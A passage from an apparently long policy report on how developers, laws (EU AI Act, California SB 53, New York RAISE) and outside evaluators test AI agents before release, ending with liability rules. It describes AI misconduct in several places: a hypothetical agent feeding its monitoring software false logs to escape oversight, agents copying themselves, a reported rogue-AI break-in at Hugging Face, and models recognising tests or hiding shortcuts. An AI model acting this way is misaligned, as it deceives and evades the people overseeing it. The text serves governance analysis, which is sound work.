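*Bare Minimum Mitigations*, which draws on a two-day workshop with 20 participants, shows what thresholds for distant threats might look like. Agents cross the first threshold when giving them up would reduce a company's productivity more than laying off half its engineers and researchers. By then, the company should still understand how its models are trained and tested, even where agents did the work, and it should be able to catch an agent starting an unauthorized training run. Agents cross the second, higher threshold when they could, within about a year and with little human help, improve AI systems enough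 that those systems could kill tens of millions of people. Before then, the company should be ready to warn its government quickly and to keep even well-funded attackers from stealing its software. Most of these measures take more than two years to prepare, so a company that waits until the threshold is close will start too late. The paper presents its thresholds as aids to communication, and they are not binding.

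A binding threshold can get a company to pay for tests of distant threats years ahead. In the earlier examples, a $20 million test was worth $5.8 million to the developer, and delaying a release by three weeks cost it $141 million. Suppose the developer has promised not to release any agent until it has checked whether the agent can copy itself, and that building the test takes three weeks. If it starts only when the agent is finished, it pays for both the test and the delay, or $161 million. If it builds the test a year early, it pays only the $20 million. Building early is cheaper as long as the developer thinks there is more than about a 12% chance that it will need the test. The test prevents no more harm than it did in the earlier examples, but the developer now has a reason to pay for it because it can't sell the agent without it.

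This assumes that the developer will keep its promise. If there is a 25% chance that the next agent will come near the threshold, the developer saves money by building the tests early only if it is at least 50% sure that the promise will still be in force by then. A company that wrote its own promise can rewrite it once keeping it becomes expensive, as Anthropic did in February 2026 with its pledge to pause, and the people who set the testing budget know this. The company also usually decides for itself whether a model has crossed the threshold. Still, dropping a public promise is embarrassing, which gives the company some reason to keep it.

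If a developer has promised only to test agents before releasing them, that promise does not require it to test the agent that nobody sells. If the promise also covers internal deployment, the developer must test that agent before January 4.

### Making the developer prove that an agent is safe

Under most threshold promises, developers don't have to add safeguards until a test shows danger. A safety case, by contrast, requires evidence of safety before the agent runs. *Safety Cases* (Clymer, Gabrieli et al., 2024) defines it as a structured argument that a system is unlikely to cause a catastrophe in a particular setting. The developer writes the argument, and an evaluator, such as a regulator or an industry committee, assesses it. Six British industries already use safety cases.

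The method has six steps. For the January agent, the developer would first describe everything involved, including the monitoring software and the staff who read its alerts. It would then list the outcomes it must prevent, such as the model's weights (the numbers that make up the trained model) leaving the server. Next it would justify its assumptions, for instance that outsiders can't break in. It would then divide the whole into parts, assess whether any part could cause a disaster on its own, and finally assess what the parts could do together.

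Clymer and colleagues describe four kinds of argument that can support the case:

- Inability: the agent couldn't cause a catastrophe in any realistic setting. Testers list the ways it might try, design easier stand-in tasks, and train the agent specially to do them. If it still fails, it probably can't manage the real thing.
- Control: the agent might be able to cause a catastrophe, but not with these monitors and restrictions in place.
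- Trustworthiness: it could cause one but reliably won't.
- Deference: AI advisers at least as credible as human experts judge it safe.

An agent that can do seven weeks of useful research is too capable for its developer to argue easily that it is unable to cause serious harm. A strong argument that the agent can be trusted not to cause such harm probably requires major advances in research. The natural argument for the January agent is therefore that the developer's control measures would prevent the harm.

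The paper gives a 0.1% chance of catastrophe over the period the case covers as an example of an acceptable risk. If a case lasts three months and the developer renews it for five years, the total chance is about 2%. Trials alone can hardly establish a figure as low as 0.1%. To be 95% confident that an agent misbehaves in fewer than one run in a thousand, testers need about 3,000 independent runs without a failure. If each run is a seven-week job, that takes roughly 400 years of agent time, though many copies can run at once.

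A weakness of safety cases is that the company with the most to gain writes them. Clymer and colleagues suggest that evaluators also read an opposing "risk case", and that auditors keep checking after approval and withdraw the certificate if the safety argument fails. This would work much better than reading the developer's document alone, if someone with enough access and skill writes the opposing case.

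### Europe's duty begins with the market

The EU AI Act puts its main testing duties on providers of general-purpose models with "systemic risk". The Act presumes such risk when training used more than 10^25 computing operations, a tenth of the figure in the American state laws. Providers must test these models, including by adversarial methods. They must also reduce the risks and report serious incidents.

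A Code of Practice, published in July 2025, gives providers a voluntary way to show that they comply. Signatories must always assess four risks: loss of control, weapons of mass destruction, cyberattacks and harmful manipulation. The Code links loss of control to tendencies such as deception and abilities such as self-replication. Before putting a model on the market, a signatory must explain to the European Commission's AI Office why the remaining risk is acceptable. This requirement is closer to a safety case than anything in the American laws. Davis Wright Tremaine's *California Enacts AI Frontier Model Disclosure Law* (2025) notes that the EU's disclosures go directly to regulators, while California makes developers publish theirs.

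The fines are large enough to change a company's decision about testing. Under the Act's timetable, the Commission has been able since August 2026 to fine these providers up to 3% of worldwide turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher. For a company with a turnover of $20 billion, the maximum is $600 million. In the earlier example, the $20 million test was worth $14.2 million less to the developer than it cost. If the developer faced a $600 million fine for skipping the test, it would run the test if it thought the chance of paying the full fine was more than about 2.4%.

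But the Act's obligations broadly apply only once a developer puts a model on the EU market. The Act exempts research and testing beforehand, and its preamble excludes models that a company uses purely for internal processes, unless those processes are essential to a product or service for others. Signatories of the Code agree to assess risk throughout a model's life, which helps with the early months of a model that eventually goes on sale, but the January agent never goes on sale. A lawyer might argue that its research was essential to the next product, but the developer would have a good counterargument.

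### California's SB 53

California's Transparency in Frontier Artificial Intelligence Act, or SB 53, has been in force since January 2026. AGORA's *California SB 53 September 2025* (2025), a copy of the statute, defines a frontier developer as one that has trained, or begun to train, a model using more than 10^26 operations. Most of the duties apply to frontier developers with annual revenue above $500 million.

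The statute requires a developer to publish a report on a model's catastrophic risks when it "deploys" the model, which means making it available to a third party. An agent used only inside the company therefore needs no public report. But a large developer must also publish a framework explaining how it manages catastrophic risk, including risk from internal use, such as a model getting around the company's oversight. The framework must also explain how the company reviews its assessments and safeguards when it decides to use a model "extensively" inside the company. Every three months, or on another reasonable schedule it chooses, the large developer must send the state's Office of Emergency Services a summary of "any assessment" of catastrophic risk from internal use. The summaries are exempt from public records requests.

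A catastrophic risk is one that could kill or seriously injure more than 50 people, or destroy more than $1 billion of property, in a single incident. The incident must involve a model giving expert help with a weapon of mass destruction, carrying out a cyberattack or serious crime without meaningful human oversight, or evading control. Ten thousand shopping agents emptying a supplier's stock would fall well short of this definition.

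SB 53 lets the company decide what an assessment contains. If a company's framework promises a two-day check before internal use, the company complies by running a two-day check. But the company must follow its framework, so the statute makes a voluntary promise a legal duty until the company changes it. The company may change the framework if it publishes the new version and its reasons within 30 days.

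A large developer that breaks the statute faces a penalty of at most $1 million per violation, and only the Attorney General can sue. Unless the Attorney General can count many violations, the penalty is far less than the $14.2 million the developer would save by skipping the test. Smaller frontier developers must provide a basic report and report incidents, but the penalty clause doesn't mention them.

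Protection for employees may do more than the fine to reveal internal dangers. A developer can't punish staff who assess these risks if they tell the Attorney General about a specific and substantial danger to the public, and these staff may be the only people who know what an unreleased agent has done. The Office of Emergency Services receives summaries but has no power to test a model itself. *Trust but Verify* (Ziosi, 2026) describes the approach as letting companies design their own safety practices while government bodies check their claims. It concludes that California still has to strengthen its evaluation system, get enough information on serious incidents, and prepare for AI that automates AI research.

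The Hugging Face break-in exposed a gap in SB 53 within seven months. Pho (2026), in *California's first AI safety law didn't cover the first rogue AI hacks*, reports that the state didn't think the break-in met the law's reporting threshold. Under SB 53, a loss of control counts as a "critical safety incident" only if it kills or injures someone, and other harm generally counts only if it comes from a catastrophic risk. OpenAI disclosed the break-in voluntarily. California later sued the company under a broader law against unfair business practices, according to *California sues OpenAI, alleges it endangered the public* (Los Angeles Times, 2026).

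In August OpenAI, which had opposed SB 53, asked California to extend it to models still in training or evaluation. According to *OpenAI asks California to strengthen SB 53 after the hack* (Constantin, 2026), developers would have to monitor such models for conduct that could get past a third party's security and expose its confidential information. This would cover another incident like the one at Hugging Face, but it might not cover an agent that paid for a server and copied itself there, because that wouldn't breach anyone's security. The duty would also be to watch for incidents, which a company can do without ever having tested what an agent might do.

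### New York and Illinois

New York's RAISE Act takes effect on January 1, 2027. New York State Assembly's *An Act to amend the general business law* (2026) repeats California's duties for internal use and most of its definitions word for word, including those of deployment and catastrophic risk, but it is stricter in a few places. A developer must report a critical safety incident within 72 hours of having good reason to believe that one has happened, while California allows 15 days. The Attorney General can seek up to $1 million in penalties for a first violation and $3 million for each later one. A company needs the state office's agreement to send its internal-use summaries less often than every three months.

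Of these laws, New York's also has the requirement that applies at the earliest stage of a model's life. The New York State Senate's *Large frontier developer disclosure* (2026) bars a large developer from developing, deploying or operating a frontier model in the state without a current disclosure statement on file. But the statement covers the company's owners, addresses and contacts, and requires no tests. Failing to file costs $1,000 a day, or $365,000 a year.

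New York has started to build up its enforcement. National Law Review's *New York RAISE Act* reports that the registration portal is open and that the Attorney General announced a dedicated AI unit on November 17. A new research center at Binghamton University will test advanced models independently, but Engadget's *New York will independently test AI models* notes that the center can study only what companies disclose publicly, so it cannot study unreleased models.

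Illinois' SB 315 also takes effect at the start of 2027. Its requirements resemble California's, but it adds independent audits of safety compliance, according to The Paypers' *New York RAISE Act*. An auditor could find that a company had promised to test its internal agents and never did, but a company that had promised very little could pass easily.

### Weaker instruments

Two other California bills concern AI certifiers and auditors. As introduced in 2025, SB 813 would have let state-approved private bodies certify AI models and given certified developers some protection in lawsuits. Applying would have been voluntary, and developers that never applied would have lost only that protection. AB 1405 would have made AI auditors register with the state and follow rules on independence, without requiring any developer to hire one. Mondaq's *California Finalizes Next Wave Of State AI And Privacy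 Regulation* lists AI auditing among the subjects of bills that the legislature passed in August 2026, but it is unclear whether either bill had become law by December. In November California also published recommendations for new legislation. Varona (2026), in *Newsom Pitches Calif. As AI Safety Leader With Framework*, summarizes them as safety standards, continuing oversight of developers and emergency powers.

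The federal government has chosen self-regulation. On September 29, 2026, President Trump and the heads of Anthropic, Google, Meta, Nvidia, OpenAI and xAI signed the White House Accord on Super Intelligence. It provides for internal controls, an outside auditor and a board committee at each company, according to the Associated Press' *Trump says top tech firms have signed accord to 'self-police' AI development* (2026). Trump called the Accord morally binding, but nobody can enforce it in court, according to NDTV Profit's *'Robust Internal Control'* (2026). Each company's own controls determine what triggers testing. An outside auditor could in principle examine an unreleased agent, so if the companies carry out the Accord, it could be more useful for internal risks than a law about sales.

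### Seven weeks that nobody sells

Applied to the January agent, the rules come out as follows.

| Rule | What the developer owes | State in December 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| Its own promise | Tests, if the promise covers internal use | The developer can change it |
| EU AI Act and Code | Probably nothing | In force |
| California SB 53 | The assessment its own framework describes, and a summary for the state | In force |
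| New York RAISE Act | Much the same, plus registration, if the agent is developed or runs partly in New York | Begins January 1, 2027 |
| Illinois SB 315 | Similar duties and an outside audit | Begins in early 2027 |
| SB 813 and AB 1405 | Nothing, as introduced | Unclear |
| White House Accord | Internal controls and an audit that no court can enforce | Signed in September |

The state laws cover the agent, which is an improvement on rules that apply only once an agent is sold, but the state may learn about it late. Current New York guidance, as National Law Review describes it, allows 30 days after the end of each quarter for the internal-use summary. The state might therefore first read about the agent on April 30, nearly ten weeks after the developer retired it. The developer should have reviewed the risks before using the agent "extensively". The statutes don't define that word, so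 it might not cover a single copy, though it would surely cover a thousand copies working for seven weeks.

Suppose that in the fifth week the agent finds that its monitoring software is slowing it down, and starts feeding the software false logs. California and New York both treat deceiving the developer to escape monitoring as a critical safety incident, even if nobody gets hurt, provided that it happens outside a test designed to provoke it and shows a materially higher risk of catastrophe. The developer would then have to report it within 15 days in California and 72 hours in New York. But the developer has to notice the false logs first, and is more likely to if it has already tested how the agent behaves around monitors. A duty to disclose also gives the developer a reason not to look for problems, and the statutes only partly offset this because the developer decides how thorough that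 testing is.

### Objections to early duties

Nobody yet knows which tests would reveal the dangers of agents two generations away, so a law that prescribes tests now might lock in bad ones. Ziosi treats this as a dilemma, because waiting may leave people exposed to serious harm. Vague duties are also a problem. Clymer and colleagues criticized a 2024 California proposal for requiring a "positive safety determination" without specifying what evidence would support one.

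A legislature can respond by specifying what a developer must show and letting the developer choose how to show it. For example, it might require evidence, before any long unattended run, that the agent can't copy itself to computers outside the developer's control. This is roughly the idea of a safety case, and it lets the tests improve without a new law. It also gives the developer more room to choose easy tests, so it works only if a competent evaluator can reject the result. SB 53 has no such evaluator. It requires the state's Department of Technology to review each year whether the law's definitions of frontier models and developers are still appropriate, but not to review the tests.

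Box-ticking is a more serious danger under the current laws. A company can publish a long framework, run the mild checks it describes and send the summary on time without learning anything. SB 53 accepts an existing system card as the public report. Outside audits help only if auditors ask whether the tests could have found the danger, and a compliance audit needn't go that far. Still, employees, journalists and rivals can criticize a poor framework once it is public, and the ban on misleading statements makes it risky to describe a weak test as a strong one.

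Cost is a weak objection to these laws. A $20 million test would cost a company with $500 million in annual revenue 4% of that revenue, but companies below that line are exempt from most of the duties, and a company with $20 billion would spend only 0.1%. A small company could still build a dangerous agent, though. The legislature acknowledged in SB 53's findings that smaller developers may one day pose catastrophic risks and that the state may then need another law. If methods improve enough for such an agent to need fewer than 10^26 operations, the statute would not cover its developer at all.

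Finally, research may move from places with strict rules to places with none. This objection is stronger for early triggers than for late ones, because a company can move its research more easily than its customers. A developer anywhere has to obey EU law to sell in Europe, but the January agent could avoid New York's Act if the developer kept all work on it out of New York. Moving a whole research staff is expensive, and complying with the present laws doesn't cost enough to justify it, but a law that could halt an internal project for months might justify the move.

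A government could avoid part of this problem by requiring a company that sells one model to explain how it tested others. For instance, before selling its July model in Europe, a company would have to show how it had tested the agents that helped to build it, wherever they ran. The government would then review the testing of the January agent, even though that agent was never sold. The review would still come after the seven weeks were over, but the developer would know in January to expect it.

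## Outside testers: who pays them and what they may see

A government that wants to know how a developer tested its January agent has to take the developer's word for it unless somebody else has looked. A third-party evaluator is a tester who doesn't work for the company that built the model. Such testers are still a minority presence in system cards, since developers ran about two thirds of the 519 evaluations in the funding mapping themselves. And an outsider may depend on the company in one respect while being free of it in another, so it helps to ask four questions separately:

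- Who chooses the tester?
- Who pays the tester?
- Who grants access, and to what?
- Who decides what the public may read?

METR reviewed GPT-5.6 Sol in June 2026. According to its *Featured Research*, METR takes no payment for assessing risks, so OpenAI did not pay for the verdict. But OpenAI supplied the model over its own connection, and METR (2026) disclosed that the company's communications and legal staff had to approve the published post. An independent researcher who buys a subscription to test a released agent can choose what to study and publish freely, but sees only what customers see, and the company can close the account.

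### Why testers may go easy on a developer

Suppose a testing firm makes $3 million a year in profit from one developer and hopes to keep the contract for five more years. It then finds a fault that would delay a release by three weeks. If a blunt report raises the chance of losing the contract from 10% to 40%, it costs the firm $4.5 million in expected profit, even if the developer has made no threats. Softening the report hurts the firm only if the fault later does damage and people conclude that the firm should have caught it, which could take years if the threat is distant.

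Testing can become more lenient even if every tester is honest. Some testers are naturally stricter than others, and a developer that can choose its tester has a reason to keep hiring the most lenient one.

Even unpaid testers depend on developers, because they need access to the models. Axios' *The people testing AI for danger can't keep up* quotes Lawrence Chan, a former METR researcher, who says that testers have to stay on the companies' "good side" because the companies give access voluntarily. This dependence matters most for distant threats, because a tester who falls out with a developer can still buy access to last year's agent but can't get an unreleased one from anyone else.

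The best evidence on this comes from pollution audits. In the Indian state of Gujarat, factories chose and paid their own environmental auditors, who tended to report emissions just below the legal limit when the true figures were higher. *Truth-telling by Third-party Auditors and the Response of Polluting Firms* (Duflo, Greenstone and colleagues, 2013) describes an experiment that assigned auditors to some factories at random, paid them from a central pool and rechecked a sample of their readings. These auditors were about 80% less likely to falsely report compliance, and their factories cut pollution. Because the experiment changed several things at once, it doesn't show how much of the improvement came from the change in how auditors were paid. Chimney emissions are also fairly easy for a second inspector to recheck, unlike an AI agent's tendency to collude.

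### Days instead of weeks

In July 2026, some testers told Axios that they were getting days instead of weeks with a model before its release. They often shared a single connection with other testers and quickly hit its usage limit. Chan thought the short testing periods, limited access and cost of good tests all arose because companies could refuse access altogether.

Building the tests can also be expensive. Chris Canal, who runs the testing company EquiStamp, described a request for a harder version of a popular cybersecurity test, in which models would have to find serious, unpublished software flaws. To build it responsibly, EquiStamp would have to buy information about such flaws at $50,000 to $100,000 each, bidding against the Russian and North Korean governments. Twenty flaws would cost $1 million to $2 million before anyone ran the test.

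Testers have an interest in asking for more time and money, and several who spoke to Axios did so anonymously. Still, their accounts match earlier reports that OpenAI gave some testers less than a week with o3.

The investigation of the Hugging Face break-in had a similar problem, though its investigators got inside the company. According to Mother Jones' *OpenAI's "independent assessment" doesn't look independent at all* (2026), three researchers from METR and another safety nonprofit initially had two days on site, later extended to six. There was so much material that they handed much of the analysis to AI agents. One of the researchers, Ryan Greenblatt, wrote afterwards that the agents' output was often wrong, overconfident or missing key details. The magazine's parent company is suing OpenAI over copyright, which is a reason to read its verdict with some care, but these facts come from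 the researchers.

### What each kind of access adds

With black-box access, a tester can only send a model prompts and read its answers. *Black-Box Access is Insufficient for Rigorous AI Audits* (Casper, Ezell and colleagues, 2024) describes two further kinds of access. White-box access gives a tester the model's weights and internal activity, which allows stronger attacks, further training and some study of how the model reaches its answers. "Outside-the-box" access covers the code, data, documents and internal test results behind the model, which help a tester decide where to look.

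When a coding agent finds an administrator's password in an old file and leaves it alone, a black-box tester can't easily tell whether the agent is trustworthy or has recognised the test. A tester with white-box access could look inside the model for signs that it recognised the test, or train it further to see whether the good behavior survives. Training records might show that the agent earned rewards for hiding shortcuts like using the password, and checkpoints, which are copies of the model saved earlier in training, could show when it stopped taking them.

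Apollo Research's *The Need for Deeper, White-Box Access to Maintain State of the Art* (2026) makes this case for loss of control in particular, because deception is the kind of fault a model's answers are least likely to reveal. Apollo is a testing organisation and would benefit from wider access, but its reasoning seems right. The paper shows what deeper access makes possible, but nobody has measured how many more faults testers find with it, and testers can also misread a model's internal activity.

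Timing matters for outside testers, as it does for a developer's own testers. Marius Hobbhahn, Apollo's chief executive, argued after the Hugging Face break-in that public release is no longer the important barrier.

Developers have reasons to limit what outside testers may see. *Ensuring mutual privacy is necessary for effective external evaluation of proprietary AI* (2025) points out that the weights of an advanced model cost tens of millions of dollars to produce, and that a leak could help people misuse the model or harm national security. Such a leak could come through a tester. METR reported two security incidents in 2026, one in which attackers stole a key to public models and another in which they probed its systems, though METR believes they reached nothing sensitive. Testers also need to keep their questions secret, because a developer that sees the questions in advance can train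 its model to answer them.

One solution is an embedded evaluator, a third-party evaluator who works inside the company with access close to an employee's. The model's weights stay where they are, and the evaluator can ask the engineers questions.

### Three weeks in the summer

METR and Redwood Research, another safety nonprofit, tried this at OpenAI from July 21 to August 11, 2026. According to the Straits Times' *External evaluators find flaws in OpenAI's AI monitoring system in pilot review*, each organisation sent one researcher, who had access to internal code, documents and some of the technical staff. Both researchers worked on company devices that never left the building, and OpenAI employees accompanied them on site.

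Outside testers found several faults in the system OpenAI uses to monitor its own agents. OpenAI says it has repaired those that affected its working safeguards, but the testers have not checked the repairs.

OpenAI received a 61-page report, and the public got a broad summary in October. OpenAI had the right to redact the summary, and the testers could not disclose on their own what it had removed. UA.News' *Evaluators find OpenAI monitoring system vulnerabilities* reports that the pilot was not meant to make the monitoring system fully transparent to the public. Some secrecy is sensible, since a detailed account of how to get past a monitor could teach people or future models to do it, but readers have to trust that OpenAI removed only the dangerous parts.

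### Anthropic and Accenture

In a September essay, Amodei promised to put independent evaluators inside Anthropic, and Altman said OpenAI would do the same. Six days after the essay, Anthropic named the consulting company Accenture as its first embedded evaluator. Anthropic's *Partnering with Accenture on embedded evaluation* (2026) promises access comparable to an employee's, including watching models in training, talking to staff and checking whether the company keeps its safety commitments. Anthropic and Accenture each expect to invest at least $1 billion over five years. Anthropic concedes that there are no standards yet for what such evaluators should see or how they should report it.

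Anthropic also pays for the work, though it said in the same announcement that pooled or government money would be better (Stanciuc, 2026, *Anthropic is funding its own independent evaluator*).

On the day of the announcement, more than 100 AI researchers, including Geoffrey Hinton, published a letter on what an evaluator needs to be independent. The Straits Times' *Anthropic picks Accenture for in-house AI safety evaluation* quotes the letter's minimum conditions: AI companies should not own or govern the evaluator or have other significant business with it, and no part of its pay should depend on what it finds.

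Accenture appears to fail the condition about other business. Anthropic (2025) had announced a joint business group with Accenture nine months earlier, and plans to train about 30,000 Accenture staff to use Claude. A harsh report could put that partnership at risk as well as the testing contract. But Accenture also expects to evaluate other developers, according to ITPro's *Anthropic moves fast on AI safety concerns with Accenture "embedded evaluator" partnership*, and a reputation for leniency could hurt its chances with them if they want credible results. Anthropic's deal with Accenture isn't exclusive, and Anthropic has been discussing a role for METR, which would use its own funds.

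An unpaid tester may still share control over what is published about its work. Tom's Guide's *OpenAI and Anthropic have a plan to stop AI from going rogue* reports that METR did its earlier assessment of Claude Opus 5.5 without pay, but that Anthropic could review and edit the summary, with METR approving the final text.

### OpenAI's four assessors

OpenAI signed agreements with four organisations on November 16. ITPro's *OpenAI pens AI safety agreement with four firms* reports that the company linked the agreements to its commitments under the White House Accord. The terms, which thezvi quotes at length in *OpenAI Somewhat Embeds Good Evaluators*, differ a good deal between organisations.

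According to UA.News' *OpenAI to embed six Apollo researchers to assess AI safety*, Apollo is sending six researchers to OpenAI for four months. They will assess four claims: that training didn't reward models for working against their developers, that strong tests don't bring out such behavior, that models haven't attempted it in internal use, and that OpenAI could detect the reasoning behind it. OpenAI can withhold information for security, intellectual property or technical reasons, but not merely because the information is unfavorable. OpenAI also chooses which staff Apollo may interview, although Apollo can suggest names.

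METR will search for misaligned behavior in OpenAI's largest reinforcement learning run so far and will set its own priorities within that run. OpenAI acknowledges that this is narrower than the survey METR had proposed. Transluce has six weeks to judge whether OpenAI's alignment tests are good enough, and a longer study of how the results affect release decisions may follow in 2027. Goodfire will study the inner workings of models during training, mainly to help OpenAI's own researchers. thezvi thinks this looks much like contract work.

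| Arrangement | Who chose the tester | Who pays | What the tester may see | What the public may read |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| METR and Redwood pilot | Agreed with OpenAI | METR takes no pay; Redwood unclear | Internal code, documents and some staff | A broad summary that OpenAI could redact |
| Accenture at Anthropic | Anthropic | Anthropic | As much as an employee, by promise | Not settled |
| Apollo at OpenAI | OpenAI | Unclear | Agreed models, periods and questions; approved staff | Apollo's conclusions, but not always the evidence |
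| METR at OpenAI | OpenAI | METR takes no pay | One large training run | Findings, after redaction |
| Transluce at OpenAI | OpenAI | Unclear | Selected models and alignment tests | Nothing on models used only internally |
| Goodfire at OpenAI | OpenAI | Unclear | Training runs and model internals | Some findings |

Accenture has the widest access on paper and the most obvious conflict of interest. METR's funding poses the least conflict of interest in the group, but METR may examine only one training run. Apollo has better publication rights than METR and Redwood had in the summer, because it may explain how redactions weaken its conclusions. It may publish what employees tell it only if OpenAI formally confirms the information or Apollo can establish it some other way, but it may disclose that OpenAI declined to confirm something.

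Altman had promised "employee-like" access, but none of the four agreements provides it. Boise State Public Radio's *OpenAI announces new AI safety program; researchers worry it won't be enough* (2026) quotes Sydney Von Arx, the founder of a safety research group, who complains that no assessor can read the company's internal messages. If an employee who isn't on the approved list approaches Apollo, Apollo has to involve OpenAI before any substantive conversation. Employees may be especially wary because OpenAI had recently fired three people who worked on safety, including its technical contact for the Hugging Face investigators. All three see the new terms as a retreat from Altman's promise. OpenAI answers that no standards exist for such work, that assessors can ask to speak to other staff, and that it expects to deepen the arrangements over time.

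The complaint about staff seems the most serious. A tester can ask for a document only if it knows the document exists, and the person most likely to mention an abandoned test or an awkward result is an engineer the company didn't think to put forward. As thezvi points out, none of the four is there to check whether OpenAI follows its own safety rules. But METR and Apollo will examine models before any customer has them, earlier than in most outside testing so far, and no law forced OpenAI to give them access.

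### Paying testers to look hard

A contract can satisfy the open letter and still reward leniency. Suppose a tester's fee is $1 million, with $400,000 of it due when the model goes on sale. The contract doesn't tie the fee to the findings, but a tester who reports a serious fault delays the $400,000 and may never receive it. Paying a fixed fee when the tester delivers the report avoids this problem. The tester may still be lenient in the hope of being hired again, so it also matters who does the hiring.

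Developers could instead pay into a common pool according to their revenue, and a separate body could assign the testers, much as the experimenters did in Gujarat. Governments could also pay testers directly. Either way, a tester's income would not depend on pleasing any one developer, though the developer would still control access unless the law required otherwise. A government may also have reasons to be lenient with a national champion.

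Charity already pays for some of this work, on a smaller scale. METR raised commitments of about $71 million in six months of 2026, while Anthropic and Accenture each expect to spend an average of at least $200 million a year. Open Philanthropy, a grant-maker, expected typical grants of $200,000 to $5 million in its 2025 call for evaluation projects. The largest would cover a quarter of the $20 million test. Testers funded by donations also face questions about their independence. METR says it takes no money from AI companies or their executives, but critics such as David Sacks, a former White House adviser, object to its ties to Anthropic's investors and staff. Barnes wrote in *ElizabethBarnes's quick takes* that METR was open to gifts from individual employees of AI companies, as long as the donors weren't senior decision-makers and the gifts made up less than half of its funding. The companies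 also let METR use their models for free, a benefit that is worth money and that they could withdraw.

Whoever funds the testers must also decide what to reward. *Both Eyes Open* (Bova, Di Stefano and Han, 2023) models a market in which the government sets safety targets and private regulators check whether AI companies meet them. Companies and regulators gradually copy whatever behavior has paid best for others. The paper compares two ways for the government to reward regulators. A bounty pays a regulator for each unsafe company it catches. A "vigilant incentive" pays a regulator unless the government finds that the regulator missed unsafe conduct it should have detected.

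A simplified version with invented figures shows the difference. A vigilant regulator spends $2 million a year more than a lax one and has a 90% chance of catching an unsafe company, compared with 10%. The bounty is $10 million. The vigilant incentive is also $10 million, and the government discovers half of all misses. After the cost of vigilance, a regulator can expect to earn this much a year from one company:

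| The company is | Bounty, vigilant regulator | Bounty, lax regulator | Vigilant incentive, vigilant regulator | Vigilant incentive, lax regulator |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Always unsafe | $7 million | $1 million | $7.5 million | $5.5 million |
| Safe only if the regulator is vigilant | −$2 million | $1 million | $8 million | $5.5 million |
| Always safe | −$2 million | $0 | $8 million | $10 million |

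A bounty works very well against a company that is unsafe whatever happens, but companies learn how hard a regulator looks and adjust. Once they behave safely under a vigilant regulator, that regulator has nothing to catch and earns less than a lax one. Regulators then stop looking, and companies cut corners again. Under the vigilant incentive, the vigilant regulator keeps the whole $10 million even though it has caught nobody, while the lax one risks losing it.

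If companies would be safe anyway, the regulator has no financial reason to be vigilant under either scheme. The vigilant incentive therefore rewards the regulator for preventing violations through vigilance, not for effort alone. It also costs the state money every year, even when nothing goes wrong.

Let g be the payment, q the share of misses that the government discovers, d the lax regulator's chance of catching an unsafe company, and c the extra cost of vigilance. When companies adjust to the regulator, vigilance pays only if

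g × q × (1 − d) > c

With these figures, the government must discover more than about 22% of misses. If it discovers only one in ten, the payment must exceed $22 million. This is a serious problem for distant threats, because a regulator that fails to test for collusion between future agents may have spent its fees long before anyone notices. A government could discover more misses by having a second team repeat some of the tests, but only those that the second team can find.

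### Testing without permission

Outsiders can also test released agents without an agreement, but a good test often resembles an attack. A researcher who hides an instruction in a web page to see whether a shopping agent will buy gift cards may be breaking the developer's terms of use. In March 2024, more than 200 researchers signed a letter asking AI companies for a "safe harbor", a promise not to punish responsible testing. According to ReadWrite's *200 AI researchers urge OpenAI, Google, Meta to allow safety checks*, they complained that broad rules against misuse left auditors afraid of losing their accounts or facing legal action. They also wanted a direct way to report faults, so that researchers wouldn't have to embarrass a company publicly to get its attention.

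Such a promise would let researchers choose what to test and publish without asking permission, and a law could make it harder for companies to withdraw the promise. A criminal caught attacking an agent could claim to be a researcher. Conditions could limit this risk, such as requiring researchers to test only on their own accounts and to report dangerous faults privately first. A safe harbor would do little to help outsiders test the January agent, though, because they would still have no access to it.

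### Whether outside tests reassure people too much

*Why AI evaluation regimes are bad*, an essay on the forum LessWrong by a writer worried about human extinction, argues that evaluation has helped the AI companies it was supposed to restrain. It names Apollo, METR and the UK's AI Security Institute as the leading examples. This could happen through false assurance. Suppose there is a 10% chance that an agent has a dangerous fault, and an outside test has a 20% chance of finding it. If the agent passes, the chance of a fault falls only to about 8%. The company may still persuade legislators that the danger has gone by announcing that independent experts found no problem, and those experts may be reluctant to correct the impression if they need access to the next model.

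One commenter on the essay replied that testers and companies will inevitably have people in common because expertise is rare. The commenter argued that critics should object to particular decisions instead of inferring harm from associations, and thought a much better criticism was that testers fear losing access if they speak out.

Outside tests don't always reassure people. METR's report on how far AI is speeding up Anthropic's research alarmed people and added to calls for regulation. The summer pilot led OpenAI to change its safeguards. If outside testers withdrew, companies would still publish system cards, but with only their own tests in them. The essay's objection is therefore strong against short tests that are run on a company's terms and find no problems, and much weaker against investigations in which testers report faults and state what they couldn't check. Testers in both cases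 still fear losing access. A law that guaranteed access would address this fear directly, since a tester could then publish a damaging report and still get access to the next model.

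## Liability, insurance and payment for findings

A law that guaranteed access would let outside testers look for a danger, but leaving the danger in place would cost the developer no more than before. Courts and insurers can raise that cost, and funders can pay people to look. All three find this easier after someone has been harmed, which is a problem when the harm would come from agents that no customer has used yet.

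### Negligence and strict liability

Under a negligence rule, a court has to decide how much care a developer should have taken. American judges sometimes compare the cost of a precaution with the harm it would prevent on average. The $20 million test would prevent an expected $200 million of damage, so a judge who knew all the figures would call the developer careless for skipping it. In practice, a court in 2029 would ask whether a sensible company in 2026 would have thought of a test that none of its rivals ran. Following industry practice isn't a complete defence, but it helps. Negligence therefore gives a developer good reason to run the tests that have become normal, which include hardly any for distant threats.

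Under strict liability, a developer pays for the harm its agents cause, however careful it was, so the developer rather than a court decides which tests are worth running. It also pays for harm that no reasonable test would have caught, which gives it a reason to run fewer agents until the tests improve. Strict liability seems the better rule for distant threats, although Polinsky and Shavell showed in a model that it doesn't guarantee enough testing.

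American courts apply strict liability to defective products, but it is unclear whether they would apply it to AI agents. In November 2026, OpenAI asked a federal judge to dismiss 41 lawsuits over a school shooting in Tumbler Ridge, Canada, arguing among other things that ChatGPT is an online service rather than a product, according to Infobae's *OpenAI pidió a un juez que desestime 41 demandas por el tiroteo* (2026).

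The same lawsuits show how a company's own checks can become evidence against it. OpenAI's safety system had flagged the killer's account, and the plaintiffs say that two employees who reviewed it recommended contacting the Canadian authorities. OpenAI replies that the case fell below its threshold for telling the police and that it had no duty to warn them. If OpenAI had never scanned its users' conversations, the plaintiffs would have had no flag to cite.

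Either rule can affect behaviour before anyone is hurt. A developer that expects to have to pay for harm in 2029 has a reason to test in 2026, provided that it expects to still be in business and able to pay.

### When the damages exceed the company

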